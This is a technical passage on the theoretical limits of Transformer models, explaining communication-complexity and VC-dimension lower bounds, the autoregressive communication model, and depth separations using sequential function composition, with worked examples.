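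For equality, nearly the whole bound depends on the demand for perfection. Choose a random whole number r(j) between 1 and 1,000 for each position j. A head gives every token equal weight. If the j-th bit of y is 1, its token has value r(j). If the j-th bit of z is 1, its token has value −r(j). All other values are 0. The sum of the values is

Σⱼ r(j) (y(j) − z(j))

which is 0 if the strings are equal. If they differ at some position, then at most one of the 1,000 choices for r at that position makes the sum 0, whatever the other numbers are. So for any distribution of inputs, some fixed choice of the r(j) gives a head that errs on at most 0.1% of them. For strings of 1,000 bits the sum never exceeds a million in size, and about 21 bits of precision are enough. A layer of this size that is right on every pair needs at least 500.

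When a task's output is a number, the proof also needs an error tolerance. In the hard inputs for sparse averaging, the average is −1 if the sets are disjoint and at least −1 + 2/q if they are not. The bound therefore holds even for heads whose output is off by as much as 1/(2q).

### Unlimited precision

If p is infinite, the bit count is also infinite and rules out nothing. One number can then hold the entire input, so Kozachinskiy argues that a bound for unlimited precision must limit the size of the network that processes the heads' outputs. He proved the first such bounds in 2024, and he and colleagues turned the proof into a general method in 2025.

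The method uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension from learning theory. The columns of a table of 0s and 1s *shatter* a set of rows if every pattern of 0s and 1s on those rows appears in some column. The table's VC dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

For a yes-or-no function f of n tokens, each division of the positions into two parts gives a table. Each row stands for one way to fill the first part, each column for one way to fill the second, and each entry is the value of f on the combined input. The split-VC dimension of f is the largest VC dimension among these tables.

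For example, let f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) be 1 if exactly one of the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) consists of two 1s. With x₁x₃ as the row and x₂x₄ as the column, two of the four rows are

| x₁x₃ | x₂x₄ = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four patterns appear, so the dimension is at least 2. It cannot be 3, because a table with three or more rows has at most four columns, and three rows have eight possible patterns.

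The theorem concerns a one-layer Transformer that computes f at an extra token after the input. It shows that the largest of H, d and P must be at least some fixed positive power of the split-VC dimension, where P is the number of parameters in the output network, which consists of ReLU units. In this model each head works on the whole embedding, so d is also the embedding dimension. The proof has four steps:

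1. Divide the tokens in the way that gives the largest VC dimension. As in the protocol, each part contributes two partial sums to every head, one of weighted values and one of weights.
2. Treat the second part's sums as adjustable parameters. There are H(d+1) of them, and they are now real numbers with no limit on their digits. Each setting defines a yes-or-no function of the first part's sums.
3. If the layer computes f, then the table of f is contained in the table of all these functions, so their VC dimension is at least the split-VC dimension of f.
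4. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons needed to compute a function. Here both numbers are polynomial in H, d and P.

The number of arithmetic operations thus replaces the number of bits. The embeddings can still be any function of token and position, and only the computation after attention is restricted.

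Function composition contains the INDEX problem, in which the rows are positions and the columns are tables. Since a table can have any pattern of entries, the split-VC dimension is at least the number of entries. For set disjointness, the rows for single-element sets are shattered in the same way, which gives the bound for three-token matching. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also use disjointness for the composition of two relations, such as finding which pairs of researchers share a co-author. They see no apparent way to compose relations with any constant number of layers, although two layers can compose functions.

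The method fails for equality. Each string equals only one other, so every column has a single 1, no column has a 1 in two rows, and the VC dimension is 1. Kozachinskiy shows that equality is in fact easy at unlimited precision. To recognise a palindrome, a layer of constant size compares each bit a(j) of the first half with its mirror image b(j) by computing a number proportional to

Σⱼ 10^(−j) (a(j) − b(j))

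This is 0 only if all the differences are 0. Precision proportional to n is enough. So equality is hard only because precision is limited, whereas function composition remains hard even with unlimited precision.

The theorem is weak for layers of realistic size. In GPT-3, each position-wise network had more than a billion parameters, and prompts had at most 2,048 tokens. With P that large, the condition holds for every task on such prompts.

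For sparse averaging, a geometric argument shows that unlimited precision helps little. Sanford and colleagues consider heads whose keys depend only on position and whose queries depend only on the querying token's position and its list of q positions. For such a head to average exactly the listed items, every set of q keys must be separable from the other n − q by a hyperplane. Hyperplanes in d dimensions can divide n points in at most on the order of n^(d+1) ways, but there are at least (n/q)^q sets of q positions. So d must be at least close to q, provided that q grows more slowly than any power of n.

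### Counting only the heads

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* limits only the number of heads, and the answer is the sign of a weighted sum of their outputs. The main result is that k heads can compute the parity of k bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) but not the parity of k + 1 bits. Communication bounds cannot show this, because two players can compute parity by exchanging a single bit.

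The proof for one head and two bits takes a few lines. The head's output is a ratio with a positive denominator, so its sign is the sign of the numerator. The numerator N(x₁, x₂) is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one bit, so

N(0,0) − N(0,1) − N(1,0) + N(1,1) = 0

To compute parity, N must be negative at (0,1) and (1,0) and at least 0 at the other two points. This would make N(0,0) − N(0,1) − N(1,0) + N(1,1) positive, but that sum is always 0. With k heads, multiplying through by all the denominators gives a sum of products of k factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product is independent of at least one of the k + 1 bits and cancels in the corresponding alternating sum.

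The construction for k heads depends only on the number c of 1s in the input. For k = 2, the heads can be chosen so that their sum is

(4c + 19)/(c + 1) − 35/(c + 2)

This equals 3/2, −1/6 and 1/4 for c = 0, 1 and 2, so its sign gives the parity.

The paper also proves that if k heads can compute a function at all, they can do so with a dimension and precision bounded in terms of k, the input length and the number of symbols. Dimension and precision beyond these bounds therefore cannot make up for having too few heads.

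With an arbitrary position-wise function after the attention layer, one head could compute the parity of n bits using only order log n bits of precision. The head would average the bits, and the function would compute the number of 1s from the average, and then its parity.

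## Turning several causal layers into a protocol

In a one-layer Transformer, only the answering token needs information from the other players, but with two layers, every token needs it. The answering token's second-layer output is an average of values that depend on the first-layer outputs of all the other tokens. To compute their share of that average, a player must know the first-layer outputs of their own tokens, and these may depend on tokens that other players hold.

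Suppose Alice and Bob each hold half of a 10,000-token prompt. In the one-layer protocol, each receiving token requires 132,096 bits for the example layer with 64 heads. Bob now needs first-layer replies for all 5,000 of his tokens, so Alice sends him about 660 million bits. She could instead send him her tokens in 85,000 bits, since each token takes 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments. Sending the tokens takes fewer bits whenever one token fits into Hdp bits, as it does in practically every model. No task needs a transcript longer than the input, so a protocol this long can't contradict a lower bound on communication.

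A cleverer two-player protocol would not help in general. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* proves this with a two-layer Transformer that decides whether the two halves of an n-bit string differ:

1. In the first layer, each token in the second half attends to the token n/2 places before it. The position-wise network outputs 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree.
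2. In the second layer, the last token averages these outputs. The average is above 0 exactly when the halves differ.

For the string 10111001, the outputs in the second half are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the average over all eight tokens is 1/8. The network needs two heads, and a dimension and precision of order log n, so its bandwidth is of order (log n)². But if Alice holds the first half of the string and Bob the second, every deterministic protocol needs n/2 bits. A deterministic protocol that simulates every two-layer Transformer must therefore exceed the bandwidth by a factor of at least order n/(log n)². Randomisation doesn't remove this obstacle, because the same network decides set disjointness if its first layer outputs 1 where both bits are 1, and set disjointness is hard for randomised protocols too. The obstacle also applies to causal models, since every token in this network attends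 only to itself and to earlier tokens.

Two players can simulate many layers with little communication only if the network is restricted in other ways. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a protocol that uses order log n bits for any fixed number of layers, but only for idealised Transformers that use positions solely through repeating patterns and short distances. This restriction lets Alice sort her tokens into a bounded number of classes and send Bob little more than the size of each class. Such a network cannot compare the halves of a string as above, because that requires matching each token with one n/2 places away.

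### Two players and a causal model

In a causal Transformer, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If Alice holds the beginning of the prompt and Bob holds the last m tokens, Alice can compute every layer of her own tokens without hearing from him. She only has to reply to Bob's attention queries, which takes L·m·H(d+1)p bits over L layers. If m is small, this is far less than the length of her input.

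However, the players' problem is now too easy. Bob has to send Alice his queries, which take Hdp bits per token. A token fits into that many bits, so he can send her his part of the prompt instead. Alice then knows the whole input and can reply with the answer. For example, suppose the task is to apply fifty functions in turn to a starting value, and Alice holds all fifty tables. She can compute the final result after one message from Bob, while a Transformer that looks up one function per layer would need about fifty layers.

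The fixed end marker makes the INDEX bound work for only one layer. From the second layer on, the marker's query can contain any information the marker received in the first layer, including the index. Alice then learns the index in the second layer and looks up the entry.

Dividing the tables among more players keeps any one of them from knowing everything, but computing f(g(x)) is still too easy under the usual rules, where players speak in turn and everyone hears and remembers every message. The holder of x announces x, the holder of g announces g(x), and the holder of f announces the answer. For tables with a million entries, this takes 60 bits. A useful model must also restrict who hears each message and how long they remember it.

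### The autoregressive communication model

Chen and colleagues designed a model with such restrictions. They call it autoregressive, the usual word for models that generate each token of a text from the ones before it.

The prompt consists of L + 2 consecutive parts, one for each player. Player L holds the first part, player L − 1 the next, and so on down to player −1, who holds the last token, where the answer must appear. In the task for which Chen and colleagues built the model, players L to 1 hold tables of functions, player 0 holds a starting value, and player −1 holds a query that the functions also use. Player i holds m(i) tokens, with m(0) = m(−1) = 1.

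Each player has a state, which at first is just their part of the prompt. The protocol runs for L epochs, and each epoch has three steps:

1. **Request.** Every player i sends a copy of their whole state to every player j > i, that is, to all holders of earlier tokens.
2. **Reply.** Player j answers each request separately, with at most 2Hdp bits for each token that the requester holds. The reply may depend only on the states of players i and j at the end of the previous epoch.
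3. **Update.** Every player adds the replies they received to their state and forgets the requests they received.

In symbols, if X(i, ℓ) is player i's state after epoch ℓ and R(j, i, ℓ) is the reply from j to i in that epoch, then

X(i, ℓ) = X(i, ℓ−1) together with R(j, i, ℓ) for all j > i

and R(j, i, ℓ) has at most 2Hdp·m(i) bits. After epoch L, player −1 must give the answer on the basis of X(−1, L).

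The model limits the replies but not the requests. Player −1 receives L + 1 replies in each epoch, so at most 2L(L+1)Hdp bits in total, regardless of prompt length. For two layers of the size above, this is about 1.6 million bits, less than a table with 100,000 entries of 17 bits each. A player with a long part receives much more, because the limit grows with the number of tokens they hold. The total transcript can still be longer than the prompt, as it was with Alice and Bob, but this no longer invalidates the argument, which now depends on whether the right information reaches player −1 within L epochs.

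The model relies mainly on two restrictions on the repliers, which *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) calls memorylessness and local one-way-ness. A memoryless player forgets each request after answering it. Under local one-way-ness, a player who receives several requests in the same epoch cannot use one of them to answer another. The paper uses the model to find a task that shallow quantum circuits can perform and small causal Transformers cannot.

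Without these restrictions, the model would be useless for lower bounds. In the first epoch, player L receives every other player's state, which at that point is just that player's part of the prompt. If player L could combine the requests, they would know the whole input and could send player −1 the answer at once. If they could remember the requests but not combine them, they could send the answer in the second epoch. Every task with a short answer would then take at most two epochs.

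Under these restrictions, player j's state depends only on the parts of the prompt that players j to L hold. A reply from j to i can depend on the parts that players i to L hold, but not on anything later in the prompt.

### Simulating the layers one by one

Chen and colleagues prove that if an L-layer causal Transformer performs the task, then the players can perform it in L epochs of this model. They state this for their composition task, but the proof works for any task whose prompts divide into L + 2 consecutive parts of fixed length. It rests on one claim:

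*After epoch ℓ, each player can compute the layer-ℓ embeddings of their own tokens.*

The proof is by induction on ℓ. Before the first epoch, the claim holds because the initial embedding of a token depends only on the token and its position. Now suppose it holds after epoch ℓ − 1. Epoch ℓ then goes as follows:

1. Player i sends their state to every player j > i.
2. Player j uses this copy to compute the layer-(ℓ−1) embeddings of player i's tokens, and multiplies them by the query matrices to obtain the queries. From their own state, player j computes the keys and values of their own tokens.
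3. For each token r of player i, player j replies with the same sums as in the one-layer protocol, taken over all their own tokens. These take H(d+1)p bits for each r, which is within the limit of 2Hdp.
4. For each of their tokens r, player i adds the sums from all players j > i. They then add the terms for those of their own tokens that come no later than r, and divide the weighted sum of values by the total weight.
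5. Player i applies the position-wise function to the results of all heads and obtains the layer-ℓ embedding of r.

So the claim holds after epoch ℓ. After epoch L, player −1 knows the final embedding of the last token and can read off the answer.

The third step relies on the order of the parts. All of player j's tokens come before all of player i's, so each of player i's tokens attends to the whole of player j's part. The causal restriction therefore affects only the terms that players add for themselves, not the sums over player j's part.

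In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) let the position-wise function read a token's previous embedding as well as the attention layer's output, to cover various forms of residual connection. The induction still works because a player's state always contains what they need to recompute the earlier embeddings of their own tokens.

As an example, suppose that L = 2, with one head and d = 1, and that all attention scores are 0, so every token a query can see has weight 1. Suppose also that each value equals the token's embedding and that the position-wise functions leave their inputs unchanged. Each layer then replaces an embedding with the average of all embeddings up to and including its own position. Player 2 holds two tokens, with embeddings 4 and 8, and players 1, 0 and −1 hold one token each, with embeddings 6, 2 and 10. Each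 reply in the table consists of a weighted sum of values and a total weight.

| Player | Start | Replies in epoch 1 | Layer 1 | Replies in epoch 2 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 8 | none | 4, 6 | none | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 6 | (12, 2) | 18/3 = 6 | (10, 2) | 16/3 ≈ 5.33 |
| 0 | 2 | (12, 2), (6, 1) | 20/4 = 5 | (10, 2), (6, 1) | 21/4 = 5.25 |
| −1 | 10 | (12, 2), (6, 1), (2, 1) | 30/5 = 6 | (10, 2), (6, 1), (5, 1) | 27/5 = 5.4 |

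Player 2 computes both layers alone. In the second epoch, player 0 sends player −1 the number 5, which already combines tokens from three players. Information from the start of the prompt thus reaches the last token both directly and through tokens in between. The replies here are the same for every requester because all the scores are 0, but in general a replier weights the tokens differently for each query.

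### Who knows what after two epochs

The table above follows one network. To see why a task might be impossible for every two-layer network, we have to track what the players can know under any protocol.

This example again has four players and two epochs. Player 2 holds a table F, player 1 holds a table G, player 0 holds a starting value x, and player −1 holds a query w. The answer is F(w, G(x)). Here x = 3, G(3) = 5, w = 2 and F(2, 5) = 8, so the answer is 8. G is far too long to fit in a reply to player 0 or player −1, and F is far too long to fit even in a reply to player 1.

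In the first epoch, the replies have the following limits:

- Player 1 sees x = 3 in player 0's request and replies with G(3) = 5.
- Player 0 can tell player −1 that x = 3. They do not know G(3) yet, because all replies in an epoch go out at the same time.
- Player 1 sees w = 2 in player −1's request but cannot use x to answer it. They can send only a short extract of G, without knowing which entry matters.
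- Player 2 sees w = 2 in player −1's request and x = 3 in player 0's, and answers each without using the other. Neither request contains G(3), so player 2 has to guess which entries of F will matter.
- Player 2 sees the whole table G in player 1's request, but not w.

The last exchange is the most likely to break a lower bound, because player 1 has a long part and may receive long replies. If F did not depend on w, player 2 could compute F(G(a)) for every entry a of G and send player 1 the results. Player 1 could then look up the right answer as soon as player −1 passed on x in the second epoch. Because F does depend on w, player 2 would have to send the results for every possible query, which is too much if there are enough queries.

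In the second epoch, player −1's request contains w = 2 and x = 3. Players 0 and 1 can both reply with G(3) = 5. Player 2 now knows w and x but no longer has G, so it cannot tell which of the entries F(2, 1), F(2, 2), … to send.

| Player | Start | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | F | F | F |
| 1 | G | G, extracts of F | G, more extracts of F |
| 0 | x = 3 | x = 3, G(3) = 5, extracts of F | the same, with further extracts |
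| −1 | w = 2 | w = 2, x = 3, extracts of F and G | w = 2, x = 3, G(3) = 5, further extracts |

After two epochs, player −1 knows which entry to ask for but has not received it. In a third epoch, they would send w = 2 and G(3) = 5 to player 2, who would reply with 8. The obvious protocol therefore needs three epochs. It is harder to prove that no protocol can finish in two, whatever extracts the players choose, as the lower bound requires.

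### Why the players may forget

The players can simulate a Transformer despite forgetting the requests because, in a causal model, attending to a token does not change that token's embedding. When a later token attends to an earlier one, its query determines how much weight the earlier token's value receives. In every layer, a token's embedding depends only on tokens up to its own position, so the player who holds it never needs the requests from later tokens again. Language models use the same property to save work when generating text, by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens and reusing them for each new token.

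In a bidirectional Transformer, early tokens also receive information from later ones. The holder of an early token would therefore need to receive and keep replies from the holders of later tokens. If the limit remained 2Hdp bits for each of the receiver's tokens, player L, who has the longest part, could receive every other player's complete input in the first epoch and send player −1 the answer in the second. The simulation would still be correct, but no task with a short answer would be hard for the players when L is at least 2.

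Causality also makes the order of the prompt important. For the composition task, Ye and colleagues put the largest table first, then the smaller ones, then the starting value and finally the query. In this hard order, the information needed first appears last. In the reverse order, the holder of the largest table would be last. The task would then be easy in the model, because the other players' inputs are all shorter and they could send them in full to that player in a single epoch.

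### What the abstraction gives away

The players can do everything a causal Transformer with the same bandwidth can do, and a good deal more.

The protocol lets a replier see the requester's whole state, while in a Transformer a token's request to earlier tokens consists only of its queries, which have Hdp bits. In the example with four players, player −1 holds up to 6Hdp bits from three separate replies after the first epoch, which the network would have merged into one embedding of Hdp bits. Chen and colleagues describe requests of limited length in an overview of their method, then let players send the whole state for simplicity. Limiting the requests to a few times Hdp bits would change the bandwidth bound by at most a factor that depends on L, which does not matter for a theorem about powers of n at a fixed depth. Even with this limit, a player could send their entire part of the prompt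 in the first epoch, because each token fits into a request of Hdp bits. In later epochs, a player's state has at most about 2L(L+1)Hdp bits per token.

In the communication model, each player's part of the prompt also behaves like one very large token. The reply to a player's request can depend on everything that player holds, whereas in a Transformer the reply to a token depends only on that token's query. Even the first token in a part can use information from the last one.

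The largest concession is unlimited computing power, which lets a replier send any function of both states instead of weighted sums. Suppose one player holds a table in which each entry points to another, and the task is to follow the chain from a given entry for 1,000 steps. That player can do this in one epoch, whereas a Transformer that looks up one entry per layer would need 1,000 layers. The protocol does not capture this difficulty because the whole chain lies within one player's part. A task is hard for the players only if its steps alternate between parts.

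Adding players does not always make the communication model more realistic. If each token had its own player, every player could send their token to player −1 in the first epoch, since one token fits into 2Hdp bits. Player −1 would then know the whole prompt. A real network adds these contributions together and keeps only Hdp bits, but the communication model keeps the replies separate. Having too few players is also unrealistic, because some replier then knows too much.

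The parts must also have very different lengths. Chen and colleagues note that if the answering player's part is at least as long as everyone else's, there is a trivial protocol in which the others send their complete inputs. The same problem arises between neighbouring tables. With the bandwidth of the earlier example, Hdp = 131,072, a player who holds 1,000 tokens may receive 262 million bits in one reply, enough for a complete table of about 11 million entries. If player 1's table has 1,000 entries, player 2's must therefore have more than about 11 million, or player 1 can have all of it after one epoch.

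These concessions let the simulation cover many kinds of layer. The induction only requires that the players can summarise their tokens in a short message and that the receiver can combine the messages. Ye and colleagues add rounds to each epoch to cover models that mix attention with recurrent layers. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) turns L stacked state-space layers, a recurrent alternative to attention, into a protocol of L rounds.

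## Choosing a task that needs one more layer

Proving that depth matters requires a task that no small causal Transformer with L layers can perform but that a slightly stronger small model can. The first condition holds if no protocol with short replies finishes the task in L epochs. The second condition excludes tasks that are hard for reasons unrelated to depth. For example, no small Transformer of any depth can output a long table at the last token, because the final embedding has only Hdp bits.

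Function composition is a natural candidate because each look-up seems to depend on the result of the one before, but its simplest form needs far fewer layers than it has look-ups.

### Composing equal tables in few layers

Suppose a prompt lists k functions as tables, with f_k first and f₁ last. Each function maps the numbers 1 to N to numbers in the same range, and each table entry is one token. The prompt ends with a starting value x, and the answer is f_k(…f₂(f₁(x))…). The obvious network has k layers, and the last token looks up one more function in each layer.

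A faster network also composes functions at the table entries. The token for entry a of f₁ holds the value f₁(a). The table of f₂ comes earlier in the prompt, so in the first layer this token can look up f₂(f₁(a)). Every other table entry does the same with the table before it, so after one layer each entry covers two functions. In the second layer, an entry of f₁ reads from the table of f₃, whose entries already cover f₃ and f₄, and so covers four functions. The number of functions each entry covers doubles with every layer.

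For example, take three functions on the numbers 1 to 4 and x = 2.

| a | f₁(a) | f₂(a) | f₃(a) | Entry a of f₂ after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | f₃(2) = 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | f₃(4) = 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | f₃(1) = 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | f₃(3) = 2 |

In the first layer, the last token looks up f₁(2) = 1. In the second, it reads entry 1 of f₂, which now holds the final answer, 3, so two layers have composed three functions. In layer ℓ the last token reads an entry that covers 2^(ℓ−1) functions, so after ℓ layers it has applied 1 + 2 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 functions, or 1,023 after ten layers.

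Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved a result of this kind for a task they call k-hop induction heads. The task repeats the induction-head step k times, and each repetition, or hop, starts from the token the previous one reached. In the sequence A C B A B D A, the first hop goes from the last A to the second B, the next goes to the second A, and the third goes to C.

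Their causal network has ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head each, constant dimension, and precision of order log n. The first two layers are the usual construction for induction heads, after which each token stores the position that one hop leads to. In every later layer, each token looks up its stored position and reads the position stored there, which doubles the number of hops. If k is not a power of two, the tokens also keep a partial result based on the binary digits of k. For k = 5, they keep the result of one hop and combine it with four hops in the last layer.

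Trained networks showed the same pattern. Sanford and colleagues trained causal Transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with k between 0 and 16. Networks with four layers handled up to 4 hops with small error, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate positions that the construction computes.

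A depth of order log k is probably the best possible, but the evidence is conditional. Sanford and colleagues derive the lower bound from the one-versus-two cycle conjecture, that parallel computers with limited memory need at least on the order of log N rounds to distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes each. The bound holds when k grows as a fixed power of n, at most √n, and the embedding dimension times the number of heads is at most on the order of k^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0.

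The autoregressive communication model can't replace the conjecture here, because the task is too easy for the players when all the tables are the same size. A player whose table has N entries may receive 2Hdp·N bits from each other player, which is enough for a whole table once 2Hdp is at least log₂ N. The holder of f₁ can therefore receive all the other tables in the first epoch. In the second epoch, that player reads x from the last player's request and replies with the answer. Two epochs are enough for any number of functions.

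### A late query and tables of unequal size

Chen and colleagues changed the task so that neither the doubling nor the sending of whole tables works. In L-sequential function composition, the input has these parts:

- **A seed** z₀, which is a number from 1 to N₀.
- **L tables** z₁, …, z_L. Table z_ℓ has N_{ℓ−1} entries, each a number from 1 to N_{ℓ−1}.
- **A query** w = (w₁, …, w_{L−1}), in which w_ℓ is a number from 1 to n_ℓ.

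The sizes satisfy N_ℓ = n_ℓ · N_{ℓ−1}. The computation starts with i₀ = z₀ and i₁ = z₁(i₀). Each later step uses one part of the query:

i_{ℓ+1} = z_{ℓ+1}(w_ℓ, i_ℓ) for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

The answer is i_L. There are n_ℓ · N_{ℓ−1} = N_ℓ possible pairs (w_ℓ, i_ℓ), and z_{ℓ+1} has one entry for each.

The prompt lists the largest table first, in the order z_L, …, z₁, z₀, w. Each table entry takes one token, as do the seed and the whole query, so n = N₀ + … + N_{L−1} + 2. The earlier four-player example, with answer F(w, G(x)), is the case L = 2 with z₂ = F, z₁ = G and z₀ = x.

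The query prevents the doubling because it comes at the end of the prompt. The token for entry a of z₁ holds i₁ = z₁(a), but it also needs w₁ to look up the next step, and in a causal model it cannot read w₁ from a later query. It could look up z₂(w₁, i₁) for every possible w₁ and keep all the results. This would work if w₁ had only two or three possible values, so the number of possible values, n₁, must be much larger than the bandwidth. If the prompt began with the query instead, every token could read it in the first layer, and the doubling could start in the second.

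The query also makes the tables unequal in length, because z_{ℓ+1} is n_ℓ times as long as z_ℓ. If n_ℓ is large enough, the holder of z_ℓ can receive only a tiny part of z_{ℓ+1}. Without the query, unequal tables would not be enough, because player 2 could send player 1 the whole composition of z₁ and z₂ in the first epoch.

### The sizes for two layers

The sizes depend on the bandwidth of the network that the task is meant to defeat. Chen and colleagues set

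K = (L·Hdp)^8 · 8^(2L²), N₀ = K^(2 + 8 + 8² + … + 8^(L−1)), n_ℓ = K^(4·8^(L−ℓ−1))

For L = 2, this gives K = (16Hdp)^8, N₀ = K^10 and n₁ = K^4, so N₁ = K^14. The prompt consists of a table with K^14 entries, a table with K^10 entries, the seed and the query. For L = 3, the prompt has three tables, with K^110, K^106 and K^74 entries in that order.

With two layers, three comparisons show why the obvious shortcuts fail:

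- Player 1 holds K^10 tokens and may receive 2Hdp bits for each of them from player 2 in an epoch. Since 2Hdp is less than 16Hdp = K^(1/8), this is less than K^10.125 bits, while player 2's table has K^14 entries.
- Player 2 could instead send player 1 the results z₂(w₁, z₁(a)) for a few values of w₁. With the bandwidth of the earlier example, Hdp = 131,072, K is 2^168 and each result has 2,352 bits. Player 1 may receive 262,144 bits per token, which is room for 111 values of w₁ out of 2^672.
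- Player 1 could send player −1 an extract of z₁ in the first epoch, without using the seed. The replies to all K^4 possible queries together have less than K^4.125 bits, so they say very little about a table with K^10 entries.

These comparisons explain the choice of sizes and why the bound on bandwidth is a small power of n, but the lower-bound proof is needed to cover every possible protocol. The prompt has about K^14 = (16Hdp)^112 tokens, so a two-layer causal Transformer fails if its bandwidth is below roughly n^(1/112)/16. Chen and colleagues state the simpler bound n^(2^(−4L)), which is n^(1/256) for two layers. They allow the number of layers to grow with n, up to roughly log log n.

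### The retrieval head and one more layer

With one more layer, a network with very little bandwidth can perform the task. The construction uses a *retrieval head*, an attention head that looks up one entry of a table.

Suppose each earlier token j has a D-bit address and some content to be read, and the querying token holds the address it wants. The key of token j is its address followed by the same address with every bit flipped, and the query is built the same way from the wanted address. The inner product of a query and a key is the number of bits on which their addresses agree, so the matching address scores D and any other scores at most D − 1. For example, address 101 becomes 101010 and address 100 becomes 100011. The inner product of 101010 with itself is 3, and with 100011 it is 2.

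The head multiplies the scores by a large number c, so each wrong token gets at most e^(−c) times the weight of the right one. With c = 40 and a million tokens, the wrong tokens together have less than 10^(−11) of the right token's weight. Chen and colleagues use a factor of order (log n)², so that the wrong tokens' weights round to zero at a precision of order log n. An address needs about log₂ n bits, so the head dimension is also of order log n.

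A causal network with L + 1 layers can perform the task as follows. Each table token gets its address (table and entry) from its position. The last token holds the query w, and in the first layer it reads the seed i₀. In layer ℓ + 1, it reads i_ℓ from table z_ℓ, using i_{ℓ−1} and, from the third layer on, w_{ℓ−1}. In the earlier example, the seed is 3, G(3) = 5 and the query is 2, so the last token obtains 3 in the first layer, 5 in the second, and F(2, 5) = 8 in the third.

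The bandwidth is of order (log n)² because each layer needs only a constant number of heads. Bounds that grow no faster than a fixed power of log n are called polylogarithmic.

### Encoders and chain of thought

An encoder can avoid most of these layers because every token can attend to the query at the end. In the first layer, all tokens read w. Once w is fixed, z_{ℓ+1}(w_ℓ, ·) is an ordinary function of i_ℓ, and the rest of the task is plain composition, which the tokens can do by doubling. For L = 3, three layers are enough:

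1. Every table token reads w, and the last token reads the seed i₀.
2. The last token reads i₁ from z₁. Meanwhile, each token of z₂ whose address contains w₁ uses its value and w₂ to read the matching entry of z₃.
3. The last token reads the entry (w₁, i₁) of z₂, which now holds i₃.

No small causal Transformer can do this in three layers. Only the first step uses the encoder's ability to attend to later tokens, since in the other two steps every token reads from an earlier part of the prompt. In general, Chen and colleagues show that 2 log₂ L + 1 encoder layers are enough. For L = 16, this is 9 layers, whereas a small causal Transformer needs 17.

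A causal model can also solve the task with one layer if it writes down intermediate results, as in chain of thought. At each step, the model looks up the next value and writes it as a new token, which it uses for the following look-up. In a single layer, a token's attention query can depend only on that token and its position, so each new token must contain w as well as the latest value. In the example, the model writes (2, 3), then (2, 5), then the answer 8. The construction uses L + 1 heads, one for each look-up, and polylogarithmic bandwidth.

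| Model | Layers | Bandwidth for L-sequential composition |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | L | At least a fixed positive power of n |
| Causal | L + 1 | Polylogarithmic |
| Encoder | At most 2 log₂ L + 1 | Polylogarithmic |
| Causal with chain of thought | 1 | Polylogarithmic |

Together with the lower bound in the first row, the constructions give three separations for every fixed L. Adding one layer reduces the bandwidth needed from a power of n to a power of log n. An encoder needs exponentially fewer layers than a causal model on this task. Chain of thought lets a single layer solve the task, which L layers cannot solve without it.

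All three results are unconditional. Earlier arguments for the benefits of chain of thought assumed that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside TC0, the class of functions computable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates. Ewer and colleagues' 2024 separation of encoders from causal models assumed that a triplet-counting problem is hard. For feed-forward ReLU networks, proving comparable results for four or more layers would require solving long-standing open problems about circuits, at least for well-behaved functions.

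The advantage of chain of thought over depth depends on the task. For k-hop induction heads, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer causal Transformer must write at least k intermediate tokens unless its bandwidth is at least of order n/k⁶. A network with about log₂ k layers needs no intermediate tokens because it does in parallel what the one-layer network writes out step by step. L-sequential composition is designed to prevent this parallel work in causal models, so the steps have to happen one after another, in successive layers or tokens.

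### Tasks with repeated inputs

Arunachalam and colleagues adapted the task to compare Transformers with quantum circuits. They call it the *iterated index function* because each step is an INDEX problem whose position comes from the previous step. They use the same sizes as Chen and colleagues, except for the factor 8^(2L²) in K, which depends only on L.

Their quantum circuits consist of gates on one or two quantum bits, have depth of order log log n, and end with a single classical AND gate. Such a circuit is too shallow to do the look-ups in order, so it checks all possible histories of the computation at once. For L = 2, a history consists of a guess for the query, a guess for the seed and a guess for i₁. There are K^4 · K^10 · K^10 = K^24 histories, and exactly one agrees with the input. Each check needs its own copy of the input. Classical circuits can send a bit to many gates without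 adding depth, but quantum circuits need extra depth of order log t to make t copies.

The input to the *iterated multi-index function* therefore contains t copies of the query, the seed and every table, where t is the number of histories. If all the copies agree, the function equals the iterated index function on the common input. Otherwise it is 0. Arunachalam and colleagues show that their circuits can compute this function. They conclude from the bound of Chen and colleagues that causal Transformers of constant depth need a bandwidth of at least a fixed power of n, with a smaller exponent than before.

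That conclusion depends on how the prompt represents the copies. If each copy has its own tokens, a causal Transformer can check the histories in the same way as the quantum circuit, because the tokens of later copies can serve as workspace. Two layers are then enough for L = 2, and for every larger fixed L:

1. Assign one history to each of t later tokens. In the first layer, each of these tokens reads the seed, the query and the table entries named in its history from the first copy. The history fixes all these addresses in advance, so one layer with a few retrieval heads is enough. The position-wise function marks the token if everything it read agrees with its history. Other heads compare each token with its counterpart in the previous copy.
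2. In the second layer, the last token reads the final value from the one marked token. With another head, it averages the results of the comparisons to find out whether any copies differ.

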